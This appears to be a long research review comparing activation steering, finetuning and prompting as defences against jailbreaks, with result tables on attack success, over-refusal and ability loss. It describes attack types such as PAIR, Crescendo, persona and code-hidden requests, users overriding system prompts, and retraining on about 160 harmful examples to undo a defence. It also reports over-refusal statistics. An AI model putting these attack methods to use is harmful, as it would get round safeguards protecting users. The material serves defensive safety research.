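The difference between the related and random concepts was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). Suppression clearly changed the model's answers, but the names of the suppressed concepts didn't seem to matter. Raising the related concepts instead to levels typical of correct detections gave similar results, correcting 19 hazards and losing 24 detections.

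This doesn't refute Guide Labs' result. Basu and colleagues wanted the model to notice danger, not to withhold information, and they did not copy in a target response. They scored the answers by searching for keywords. They also appear to have let the model choose tokens partly at random, so some answers might have changed without steering.

The most obvious omission from the March test is still a control that suppresses random concepts. If that also cut harmful answers sharply, the drop would mostly reflect damage to the model's writing. Ding and colleagues used a random control to rule this out for REINS, but nobody has published the equivalent figure for harmful requests to Steerling-8B.

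### A test that would settle the claim

The smallest adequate test would use one model in four conditions: unchanged, steered, finetuned, and finetuned then steered. Steerling-8B is the obvious candidate because it has a concept module that Guide Labs can steer, which LLaMA lacks. Madsen and colleagues have already finetuned Steerling-8B on general instructions, so they could also finetune the base version on the 10,000 corrective examples.

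The researchers would test every condition on the same harmful and harmless prompts, none of which they had used to choose concepts, set the steering strength or train the model. With 500 prompts of each kind, the test could detect differences of about 6 percentage points between rates near 30%. The judge would not know which condition had produced an answer, and would distinguish refusals from other safe answers and from unusable text.

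The combined condition shows whether the two methods stop the same harmful answers. For example, if the ASR were 80% with no intervention, 29% with steering and 35% with finetuning, and the methods failed independently, the ASR with both would be about 80% × (29/80) × (35/80), or 13%. If every request that got past steering also got past finetuning, the ASR would stay at 29%, so adding finetuning to steering would not help.

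Rao and colleagues ran a test of this kind with their WildGuard classifier instead of steering. The classifier checked each request and response and substituted a refusal when it detected harm. They applied it to two versions of the Tulu 2 chat model, one with extra safety training, using 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all worded like jailbreaks.

| Condition | ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
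|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Classifier | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Safety training | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Both | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The classifier eliminated 97% of successful attacks on the version without safety training, but only 70% of those on the version with it. The two protections overlapped, though using both was still better than using either alone. The refusal rates on harmless prompts are too imprecise to rank the conditions, because 1.2% of 250 prompts is only three refusals.

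The starting rate of 79.8% is almost identical to Steerling-8B's, and the classifier reduced it to 2.4%, also without changing the model's weights. The two results can't be used to rank the methods because the models and prompts differ. They suggest, however, that any comparison of ways to avoid finetuning should include a separate classifier, even though this one needed about 87,000 training examples.

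Adding a few conditions to the four in the March post would answer its remaining questions. Running suppression and response steering separately would show how much each contributed to the 29% result, and suppressing random concepts would test whether the choice of concepts mattered. Finetuning separate copies of the model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples would show how many examples finetuning needs to match steering.

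## How does steering compare with finetuning and prompting on the same model?

Guide Labs steered one model and finetuned another, so its test couldn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Other studies apply every method to the same model, and their results depend on the task. A trained steering vector does about as well as light finetuning at making a chat model mention or avoid an ordinary concept, and a written instruction usually does better than either. In the most direct comparison on stopping jailbreaks, finetuning reduced harmful answers far more than steering did, though ordinary safety finetuning also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

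### What finetuning can do that a fixed vector cannot

Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) compares the changes that weight updates and steering make to a module's output. It points out that finetuning can use the model's nonlinear transformations, while most steering methods make only linear changes.

Finetuning and steering have different effects even on a linear layer. Suppose the layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W. Finetuning adds ΔW to the matrix, which changes the output by ΔWh, so the change depends on h. Steering adds a vector v to the output, and this change is the same for every h.

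Suppose the first entry of an activation measures harmfulness and the second measures refusal, and finetuning learns a weight change ΔW that adds half the first entry to the second. A harmful request with the activation (3, 1) then has (0, 1.5) added to it, while a harmless one with (0, 1) is unchanged. Steering with the fixed vector (0, 1.5) would push both towards refusal. Finetuning can therefore learn to push activations towards refusal in proportion to harmfulness, whereas a fixed vector needs a separate test to decide when to apply it. Steering methods that calculate a new edit for each activation, such as AlphaSteer, partly remove this limitation.

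### Adding an ordinary concept

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing prompting, finetuning and steering. It tests general concepts, such as terms related to apple trees, rather than harm. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the benchmark to test RePS, a new way of training steering vectors, on instruction-tuned Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

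Each concept had 72 instructions, each paired with one response that included the concept and one that didn't. Each method was tested on ten new instructions, five to choose the steering strength and five to score the result. A language model judge rated the answers from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that expresses the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

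RePS trains a vector w in both directions. When the vector is added, the response with the concept should become more likely than the one without it. When the concept is removed, the reverse should happen. The removal step is

h' = h − max(0, h·w)w / ‖w‖²

With w = (0, 1), this changes (3, 4) to (3, 0) but leaves (3, −4) unchanged, because (3, −4) has no positive component along w to remove.

The finetuning method in the table is LoRA. The table also includes two untrained sources of steering vectors from the original benchmark. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the 27B test used different concepts and longer answers.

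| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, trained with RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.982 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | not tested |

The trained vector beat LoRA on the two larger models. But the LoRA finetuning was very small, with rank-4 updates to four layers, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a wider search for good settings might have improved it. The result doesn't show that steering would beat full finetuning on thousands of examples.

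Differences of means and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, the steering methods that much of the work on refusal relies on, scored less than half as much as the trained vectors. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of SAEs and argues that they can outperform simple baselines. It also notes that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers trained these models to follow instructions. That objection hardly matters to someone choosing a method for a chat model, but a written instruction should work less well on a base model like the one Guide Labs steered.

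### Suppressing a concept when the user asks for it

To test suppression, Wu and colleagues applied the same vectors with negative strengths and rewrote the requests to draw out the concept. They reversed the concept rating, so that an answer without the concept scored 2. They compared steering with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model to avoid the concept.

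In a second test, users told the model to ignore its system prompt. The test used 20 rules about the form of an answer, similar to "include a telephone number", and a program checked whether the answer broke them. For this test, the researchers also tried putting the instruction after the user's message.

| Test | Method | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that invite the concept | Instruction before the request | 1.297 | 1.258 |
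| | Steering vector | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Users override the instruction | Instruction before the request | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| | Instruction after the request | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| | Steering vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompting worked better than steering until users argued against the prompt's instructions. A user's message can contradict a written instruction, and a model that is good at following instructions may obey the user. The message cannot turn off steering's edit to the activations, but it can change the activations being edited.

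The advantage depended on the attack. When the user's message instead contained many example exchanges that broke the rule, steering the 12B model worked about as well as placing an instruction after the request, and much better than placing it before. Placing the instruction after the request also made the model more likely to reveal the instruction.

These concepts and rules were harmless, but the results agree with the earlier PaCE experiment on jailbreaks, where suppressing concepts made LLaMA2-13B-Chat safer than prompting it with a list of concepts to avoid.

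### Steering only the prompt

Most steering vectors act on every token, which can damage the text throughout an answer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains vectors that are applied to only a few tokens of the prompt. A model stores intermediate results for each prompt token and uses these through attention as it writes, so changing them continues to affect the answer without further steering.

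Bao and colleagues also trained the steering strength together with the direction. Developers normally choose the strength after training the direction, which can mean generating hundreds of responses for each vector. Learning both at once can be unstable because the edit is the strength times the direction, αv, so a large change in either changes the whole edit. Bao and colleagues derived starting sizes and learning rates that balance the two. For activations with n entries, both values should scale with 1/√n for the direction and with √n for the strength. With 4,096 entries, these factors are 1/64 and 64. Developers still need to do some tuning, but only once for a given layer of a model.

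With this training, vectors applied only to the prompt scored higher on AxBench than vectors applied to every token. They also better balanced general ability with resistance to users trying to defeat concept suppression. On Qwen2.5-32B, they could remain effective in contexts of about 1,000 tokens, but long conversations exceed that length.

Applying a steering vector only to the prompt is a disadvantage for safety when an answer turns harmful partway through, because the vector is no longer being applied by then. TRACE can still change its edit at that point.

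### Finetuning and steering against jailbreaks

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with finetuning on harmful requests, using two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For steering, it used conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds a refusal vector only when the activations signal a harmful request. The two finetuning methods were supervised finetuning (SFT) on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs from a public safety dataset.

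The attack success rate (ASR) below is an average over four jailbreak methods applied to requests from JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. Over-refusal is measured on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. General ability is an average over five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation.

| Model and method | ASR | Over-refusal | General ability |
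|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original chat model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama, SFT | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama, DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 64.5% |
| Llama, CAST | 35.5% | 28.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen, original chat model | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen, SFT | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen, DPO | 32.4% | 16.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen, CAST | 58.9% | 12.6% | 69.8% |

CAST stopped 17% of the successful attacks on Llama and 7% of those on Qwen, while the two finetuning methods stopped between 49% and 84%. On Llama, CAST was worse than SFT on all three measures. It also lowered the model's score on grade-school math problems from 74.4% to 58.0%. CAST should steer the model only when it detects a harmful request, so its test for harm probably triggered on some ordinary questions.

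This is strong evidence against CAST as a defence against jailbreaks, but weaker evidence against steering in general. CAST dates from 2024 and adds a single vector, and the comparison did not include PaCE, TRACE, REINS or AlphaSteer. Every harmful request was a jailbreak, which may hide the signs of harm that CAST checks for, so CAST might do better on direct requests.

After finetuning with DPO, Llama had the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

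### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

Chua and colleagues designed HARC to avoid that drawback. They first measured the directions for harmfulness and refusal under three kinds of jailbreak. When a prompt gave the model a persona without rules, the harmfulness signal appeared but the refusal signal did not. The reverse happened when an attacker's model had reworded the request. Hiding the request in code suppressed both signals. In the first two cases, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its harmful answer, apparently too late to prevent it.

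HARC uses LoRA to finetune the model so that both signals are high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. For a harmful request, it minimises

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

where each p is the cosine similarity between an activation and the direction, and m is the level that both should reach. If m is 0.5 and the similarities are 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive similarity with either direction. The same training applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, in order to catch harm that the model recognises only as it writes. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

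The formula pushes each signal towards its own target, which doesn't by itself make one signal cause the other. Finetuning may still create a causal link between them, as in the ΔW example, because that is one way to meet both targets.

| Model and method | ASR | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama, HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 66.0% |
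| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen, HARC and DPO | 26.0% | 5.7% | 71.1% |

HARC cut the attack success rate by nearly four fifths on both Llama and Qwen, and it also reduced over-refusal on XSTest. On a second set of harmless requests, over-refusal rose slightly for Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell for Qwen. Adding DPO helped Llama but nearly doubled Qwen's attack success rate.

Chua and colleagues trained HARC and SFT on the same data to isolate the benefit of the new loss. But SFT lacked the term that keeps harmless answers close to the original, which could partly explain why HARC over-refused less.

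HARC also depends on the model detecting harm. Against requests hidden in code, it lowered the attack success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. Someone with access to the weights could undo HARC by training the model on roughly 160 harmful examples.

HARC is a form of finetuning, but its targets come from steering research. Chua and colleagues found the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using differences of means. Directions that work poorly as fixed edits may therefore still be useful as targets for finetuning.

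### Steering a model after safety training

Developers can also add steering to a finetuned model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each: ordinary SFT; reasoning SFT, which taught the model to write out its reasoning about safety before answering; and ORPO, a form of preference training.

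Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless examples and 4,000 safety examples. ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, so it used a different dataset of 11,179 prompts. Differences in results between ORPO and SFT may be partly due to the data.

The researchers measured ASR on 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which mixes direct requests with six types of jailbreak. Llama Guard 3 judged whether the answers were harmful. They measured over-refusal on XSTest by checking the answers against a list of refusal phrases.

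| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
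| Qwen | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Finetuning results vary widely with the method and the model. On WildJailbreak, SFT removed only 14% of the harmful answers from Llama and 25% of those from Gemma, while ORPO removed 94% of Gemma's. A steering method could therefore look better or worse than finetuning depending on which finetuned model it was compared with. Small differences may also be noise, since two runs of the same Gemma model gave different refusal results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

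Nguyen and colleagues then added a refusal direction to the trained models, using 250 of the WildJailbreak prompts. They didn't report steering the base models, so we can't tell from the study whether steering could replace the training.

What steering achieved depended on the model and on where it was applied. The researchers compared the layers where the refusal direction was largest with the layers where swapping activations had most effect on refusal. Steering worked better in the first group:

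- In Gemma after reasoning SFT, it lowered ASR by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 in the second group.
- In Gemma after SFT, it lowered ASR by 8 points, compared with 4.6.
- In Qwen after SFT, it lowered ASR by 28.2 points, compared with 10.8.

The largest of these reductions would bring Qwen's ASR down to about 7%, below the 18.8% it reached with ORPO. But Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, collapsed when those layers were steered, so some of the apparent safety may have come from damage to the model. Gemma's MMLU score remained stable. In Llama after SFT, steering at a strength of 5 lowered the score from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a strength of 10 lowered it to zero.

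Steering can also help correct excessive safety training without retraining the model. Subtracting the refusal direction from the ORPO version of Gemma lowered over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4% and raised the attack success rate (ASR) only marginally.

Narrowing the edit to a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step, did not help. It made Llama repeat itself and barely changed the attack success rate in the supervised-finetuned version of Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma's other heads compensated for the edit, since many of them contributed about equally to refusal.

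### Can an edit remove harm and nothing else?

*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for changing the training data. Erasing a harmful concept means editing activations so that they carry no information about it. A linear edit can do this when the concept lies along straight directions, but Yang and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless concepts are often mixed in more complicated ways.

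Suppose harmful requests have the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), harmless ones have (0, 1) and (1, 0), and all four are equally common. Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction to steer along. The activations still separate the two groups perfectly, because the two entries are equal only for harmful requests.

Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that replacing every activation with the same average distorts the activations less than any other edit that removes all information about harm. If this were true, removing all of that information would always ruin the model.

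The theorem is false as stated, and the same four activations are a counterexample. Setting the first entry to 0.5 produces (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), each equally common among harmful and harmless requests. This edit removes all information about harm but keeps the second entry. It moves each activation by a squared distance of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for replacing every activation with the average. A correct version would need further assumptions about how harmful and harmless information are mixed.

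The weaker claim that simple edits may fail when concepts are mixed is still plausible. But steering only has to change the model's answer, which doesn't require erasing a concept perfectly. The model also needs some information about harm to refuse the right requests.

Yang and colleagues also propose a practical method, COCA, that doesn't depend on the theorem. GPT-4o rewrites the training answers so that the model learns to reason about a request, name any unsafe concepts in it, and then refuse or answer. The training set combined 10,000 illegal requests with 60,000 helpful instructions.

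They used this data to train two kinds of activation edit. One is LoFiT, which adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads. The table compares LoFiT trained on this data with LoFiT trained on ordinary refusals and LoFiT trained on answers with reasoning from an earlier approach. It also includes CAST and affine concept editing (ACE), which need no training. ACE sets the refusal component to a fixed level. ASR here is the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, averaged over six jailbreaks.

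| Method | Llama-3.1-8B ASR | Qwen-2.5-7B ASR | Llama, maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, ordinary refusals | 44.9% | 40.0% | 43.6% |
| LoFiT, earlier reasoning data | 17.1% | 18.6% | not reported |
| LoFiT, COCA data | 10.4% | 16.9% | 44.3% |
| CAST | 40.5% | 39.3% | 43.9% |
| ACE | 9.3% | 8.8% | 7.3% |

ACE had the lowest ASR but destroyed Llama's ability to do maths and write code, probably because it also made the model refuse ordinary questions. CAST preserved that ability but stopped few jailbreaks, as it did in Chua and colleagues' test. The official chat version of Llama had an ASR of 17.7%, compared with 40.5% for CAST, so CAST was probably applied to a less safe version, which the main text doesn't identify.

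The earlier reasoning data produced most of COCA's improvement over ordinary refusals. Naming the concepts brought a further reduction, which was large on Llama and small on Qwen. The gain from reasoning data fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that reasoning SFT beat ordinary SFT on StrongREJECT in all three models. Part of this gain may come from having the model consider the request before it answers, which lengthens every response.

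COCA's results often support using better training data more than they count against steering, because LoFiT, like steering, edits activations during generation and leaves the original weights unchanged. With the same kind of edit, better examples reduced Llama's attack success rate from 44.9% to 10.4%. Good examples of when to refuse may therefore matter more than the choice between steering and finetuning.

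### What each method costs

The number of examples varies more within each method than the usual contrast between "training" and "no training" suggests.

| | Written instruction | Activation steering | Safety finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | None, or a few in the instruction | 72 pairs per concept for RePS; 70,000 examples for COCA | 20,000 for SFT by Nguyen and colleagues |
| Changing a policy | Edit the text and test it | Find a new vector, choose its strength and test it | Revise the examples, retrain and test |
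| Extra computation per token | Attention to the instruction | One addition per activation entry at each steered layer; none after the prompt for prompt-only vectors | None once the changes are part of the weights |
| Access | Text input | Activations during generation | Weights, or a provider's finetuning service |
| Removal | Delete the text | Stop the edit | Restore the old weights or detach the LoRA weights |

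Nguyen and colleagues ran each finetuning on a single A100 GPU, with three passes through the data, but don't report how long it took. For a steering vector, much of the work may be choosing the strength. After a policy change, all three methods need new tests of ASR and over-refusal, which could take longer than making the change.

An operator may need several policies at once, for example a stricter one for children. Merging LoRA weights into the model removes their extra computation, but a merged model has only one policy. Keeping the weights separate lets the operator switch between policies. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a separate rank-4 LoRA update adds about 33,000 multiplications per token to the 16.8 million the matrix already needs, or 0.2%. A steering vector for the same model needs only 4,096 additions per token at each steered layer, so the difference in computation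 is unlikely to determine which method an operator chooses.

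## What happens to harmless requests, and can steering be limited to harmful ones?

Steering that acts on every request can make a model refuse harmless ones and worsen its other answers. Limiting steering to requests that look harmful largely protects ordinary requests, but it protects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones less well. Developers also need labelled examples to fit a detector for harmful requests.

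### What constant steering costs

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that already had safety training. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 24,576 features on the model's activations after one early layer. When the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, 52 features were active on at least two tokens. They strengthened each of these features in turn on 250 WildGuard prompts and chose feature 22373, which raised refusals of harmful requests the most.

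Their method, clamping, sets the feature to a fixed value c at every token. Since the researchers keep whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, clamping amounts to

h' = h + (c − f)d

where f is the feature's current strength and d is its direction. With c = 12, an activation that lacks the feature receives 12 units of d, while one that already has 9 units receives 3. Harmless requests, which normally activate a refusal feature less, therefore tend to get the larger push.

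The table shows the effect on WildGuard prompts, two tests of ability, and Crescendo, an automated attack in which GPT-4o leads the model towards a harmful goal over up to ten turns. The second row shows results for a written instruction to be responsible and resist repeated attempts at persuasion.

| Condition | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Crescendo ASR | MMLU | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
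| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Written instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused nearly every harmful request, but also two thirds of the harmless ones. Its MMLU score fell most of the way to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

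The Crescendo column is too unreliable to rank prompting against steering. In another run with what appears to be the same written instruction, the attack success rate (ASR) was 71.2% instead of 29.4%. O'Brien and colleagues see this discrepancy as a sign of how hard it is to use a language model as the judge. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, the instruction raised refusals from 21.6% to 55.2%, more than steering did at either strength.

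The steered model scored lower on the benchmarks because of the clamping, not because it refused to answer. The researchers found no refusals among its answers, and passing the activations through the SAE without steering barely changed the scores. On MMLU, the steered model picked option C far more often than the unsteered model did.

To test whether refusal was a special case, the researchers also clamped feature 216, which makes the model write about philosophy. The model's scores fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature, and it began to invent facts, such as that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that the loss comes from forcing a feature to a high value everywhere, not from a conflict between safety and ability. However, feature 216 is only one control, and the researchers found it in the same refusal as the refusal feature, so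 testing a larger set of unrelated features would give stronger evidence.

### How much strength is needed?

The side effects of steering depend heavily on its strength, and different attacks call for different strengths. Against attacks that append an optimised string to a request, clamping two refusal features at only 4 cut Phi-3's ASR from 53.8% to 13.0%. MMLU fell by three points and the maths score rose slightly, but O'Brien and colleagues don't report how often the model refused harmless requests at this setting. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewording the request, was much harder to stop. Clamping feature 22373 at 6 reduced PAIR's ASR only from 91.4% to 82.0%, and the clamp had to be raised to 12 to reduce it to 10.0%.

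The same researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a feature of its own and found that ability can collapse suddenly.

| Clamp value | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

Raising the steering strength from 2.5 to 3.0 increased refusals of harmful requests by about two points but lowered the maths score by more than 50. A developer who tuned the strength on refusals alone would miss this drop. At a strength of 1.5, the model refused noticeably more harmful requests than it did without steering, with only a small loss in performance.

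O'Brien and colleagues tried multiplying the feature's existing value in Phi-3 instead of fixing it, so that steering would have no effect where the feature was absent. Multiplying by 100 left MMLU nearly unchanged, but it raised refusals of XSTest's harmless requests from 21.6% to 32.8% without increasing refusals of its harmful ones. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU to 1.8%, evidently because the feature has small values on ordinary exam questions too, and these become large when multiplied.

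### The same trade-off in newer models

Results for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models show how indiscriminate a refusal feature can be. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for the models and looked for a refusal feature using one example, a refusal to help with hacking. They then added the feature's direction at a single layer, to every token except the first. The table gives refusal rates before and after steering. Arditi and colleagues assembled the mixed set.

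| Model and dataset | Harmless refused | Harmful refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, XSTest | 4.4% → 9.6% | 59.5% → 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WildGuard | 4.3% → 18.3% | 26.3% → 40.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed set | 0.9% → 10.6% | 41.7% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 3.2% → 51.6% | 68.5% → 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, WildGuard | 4.4% → 30.7% | 40.5% → 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed set | 0.8% → 28.5% | 76.0% → 93.0% |

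In the 4B model, steering increased refusals of harmless requests more than refusals of harmful ones in all three datasets. On XSTest, the refusal rate for harmful requests could rise only a little further, but this doesn't explain the result on WildGuard, where the model still failed to refuse 45% of harmful requests after steering.

He et al. wanted the model to refuse everything, so the needless refusals count as successes by their standard, though they would be failures in a safety measure. These refusals suggest that this feature produces refusals without distinguishing well between harmful and harmless requests. The study scored refusals by matching phrases and did not test the steered models' general abilities.

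In a control test, adding the direction of a random feature cut refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero. The choice of feature therefore matters, though the model may have just written nonsense.

### Choosing features with fewer side effects

Phi-3's two best refusal features had different side effects at the same clamp value of 12. On WildGuard, the model refused 96.0% of harmful requests and 68.4% of harmless ones with feature 22373, compared with 79.1% and 19.5% with feature 20528. Its maths score was 35.6% with feature 22373 and 76.9% with feature 20528. Because features can differ in this way, developers could save work by discarding those with the worst side effects before testing any.

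Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether cheap statistics can forecast such differences. The study took 300 features from each of four models and measured two kinds of side effect. One is stability, which is high when steering changes the logits in a similar way in every context:

S = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

where Δᵢ is the change in the logits in context i and Δ̄ is the average change. If steering changes two logits by (1, 0) in one context and by (0, 1) in another, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and S is 0.71. Identical changes would give 1. The other measure, collateral spread, counts how many features in a later layer move by more than 0.05 and divides by the size of the effect on the logits.

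A later feature responds to particular directions in the activation, so a small push changes it in proportion to how much the push overlaps with those directions. Pushing a feature whose direction lies close to those of many others should therefore disturb more of them. Duan trained a simple regression on this closeness, along with statistics such as how often features are active together, and it ranked features outside its training data.

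In Llama-3.1-8B, the features that the regression ranked as cleanest had 26% less collateral spread than those it ranked as messiest, but they were not significantly more stable. The cleanest features did better on both measures in GPT-2 and only on stability in Pythia-70M, and they had 4% less collateral spread in Gemma-2-2B. The most informative statistic differed between models, so developers would have to refit the regression for each one.

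A ranking like this could shorten the search, but it can't replace tests of the steered model. Duan applied a weak push to the last token of short Wikipedia passages and did not measure refusals or benchmark scores. Even a feature that steers cleanly towards refusal would cause needless refusals if it acted on every request.

### CAST: steering past a threshold

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, uses two vectors. A behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusal, and a condition vector c helps decide whether to push at all. The method first projects the activation onto the condition vector:

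proj(h) = (h·c / c·c)c

It then compares h with this projection by cosine similarity and adds αv only if the result passes a threshold θ:

h' = h + αv if sim(h, proj(h)) > θ, and h' = h otherwise

Suppose the condition vector c is (1, 0) and the threshold θ is 0.4. The activation (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) onto c, and its cosine similarity to that projection is 0.6, so CAST steers it. The activation (1, 4) has the projection (1, 0) and a similarity of about 0.24, so CAST does not steer it.

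Here the similarity is the absolute cosine between h and c, which measures how much of the activation lies along the line through c, in either direction. Harmful requests may score higher or lower than harmless ones, so the rule can apply steering either above or below a threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model based on Llama 3, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048. Lee and colleagues also apply a function that compresses large values in the projection, which they say makes the behaviour more predictable.

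The test runs once, while the model reads the prompt. If it detects harm, the refusal vector steers every later token. If it doesn't, nothing checks the answer, so an answer that turns harmful partway through isn't steered.

To find the condition vector, the researchers had a language model write 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories, 4,050 in all, and paired each with an ordinary instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and took the direction along which the centred averages varied most. They then searched for the layer, threshold and comparison (above or below the threshold) that best separated the two groups. They tested the result on 450 other harmful prompts and 500 other harmless ones. Each cell below gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless ones.

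| Model | No steering | Constant steering | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Danube 3 Chat 4B | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |
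| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |

Constant steering made most of these models nearly useless, while CAST kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful requests and raised the refusal rate for harmless ones by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. On the same prompts, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse, refused 88.4% of the harmful requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST therefore brought some weakly protected models to about the level of a safety-trained one, at least on direct requests. Lee and colleagues also built separate conditions for individual kinds of harm.

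The table also allows a rough estimate of how often the detector fired. If its mistakes have nothing to do with whether the model would have refused anyway, the share of requests it flagged is

d = (CAST − no steering) / (constant steering − no steering)

For Hermes 2 Pro, this gives 64.0 / 78.7, or 81%, of the harmful requests and 1.4 / 90.8, or 1.5%, of the harmless ones. Even constant steering made Danube refuse only 77% of harmful requests, so a perfect detector would not have helped it much.

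These conditions were favourable because the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless examples used to fit the detector, and most ordinary instructions look nothing like a request for a weapon. In Chua and colleagues' test on XSTest, by contrast, CAST raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests by 17.4 percentage points. The two results are compatible because a detector can easily separate recipes from bomb-making requests and still misclassify a question about how to kill a computer process as harmful.

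### Using a separate classifier as the trigger

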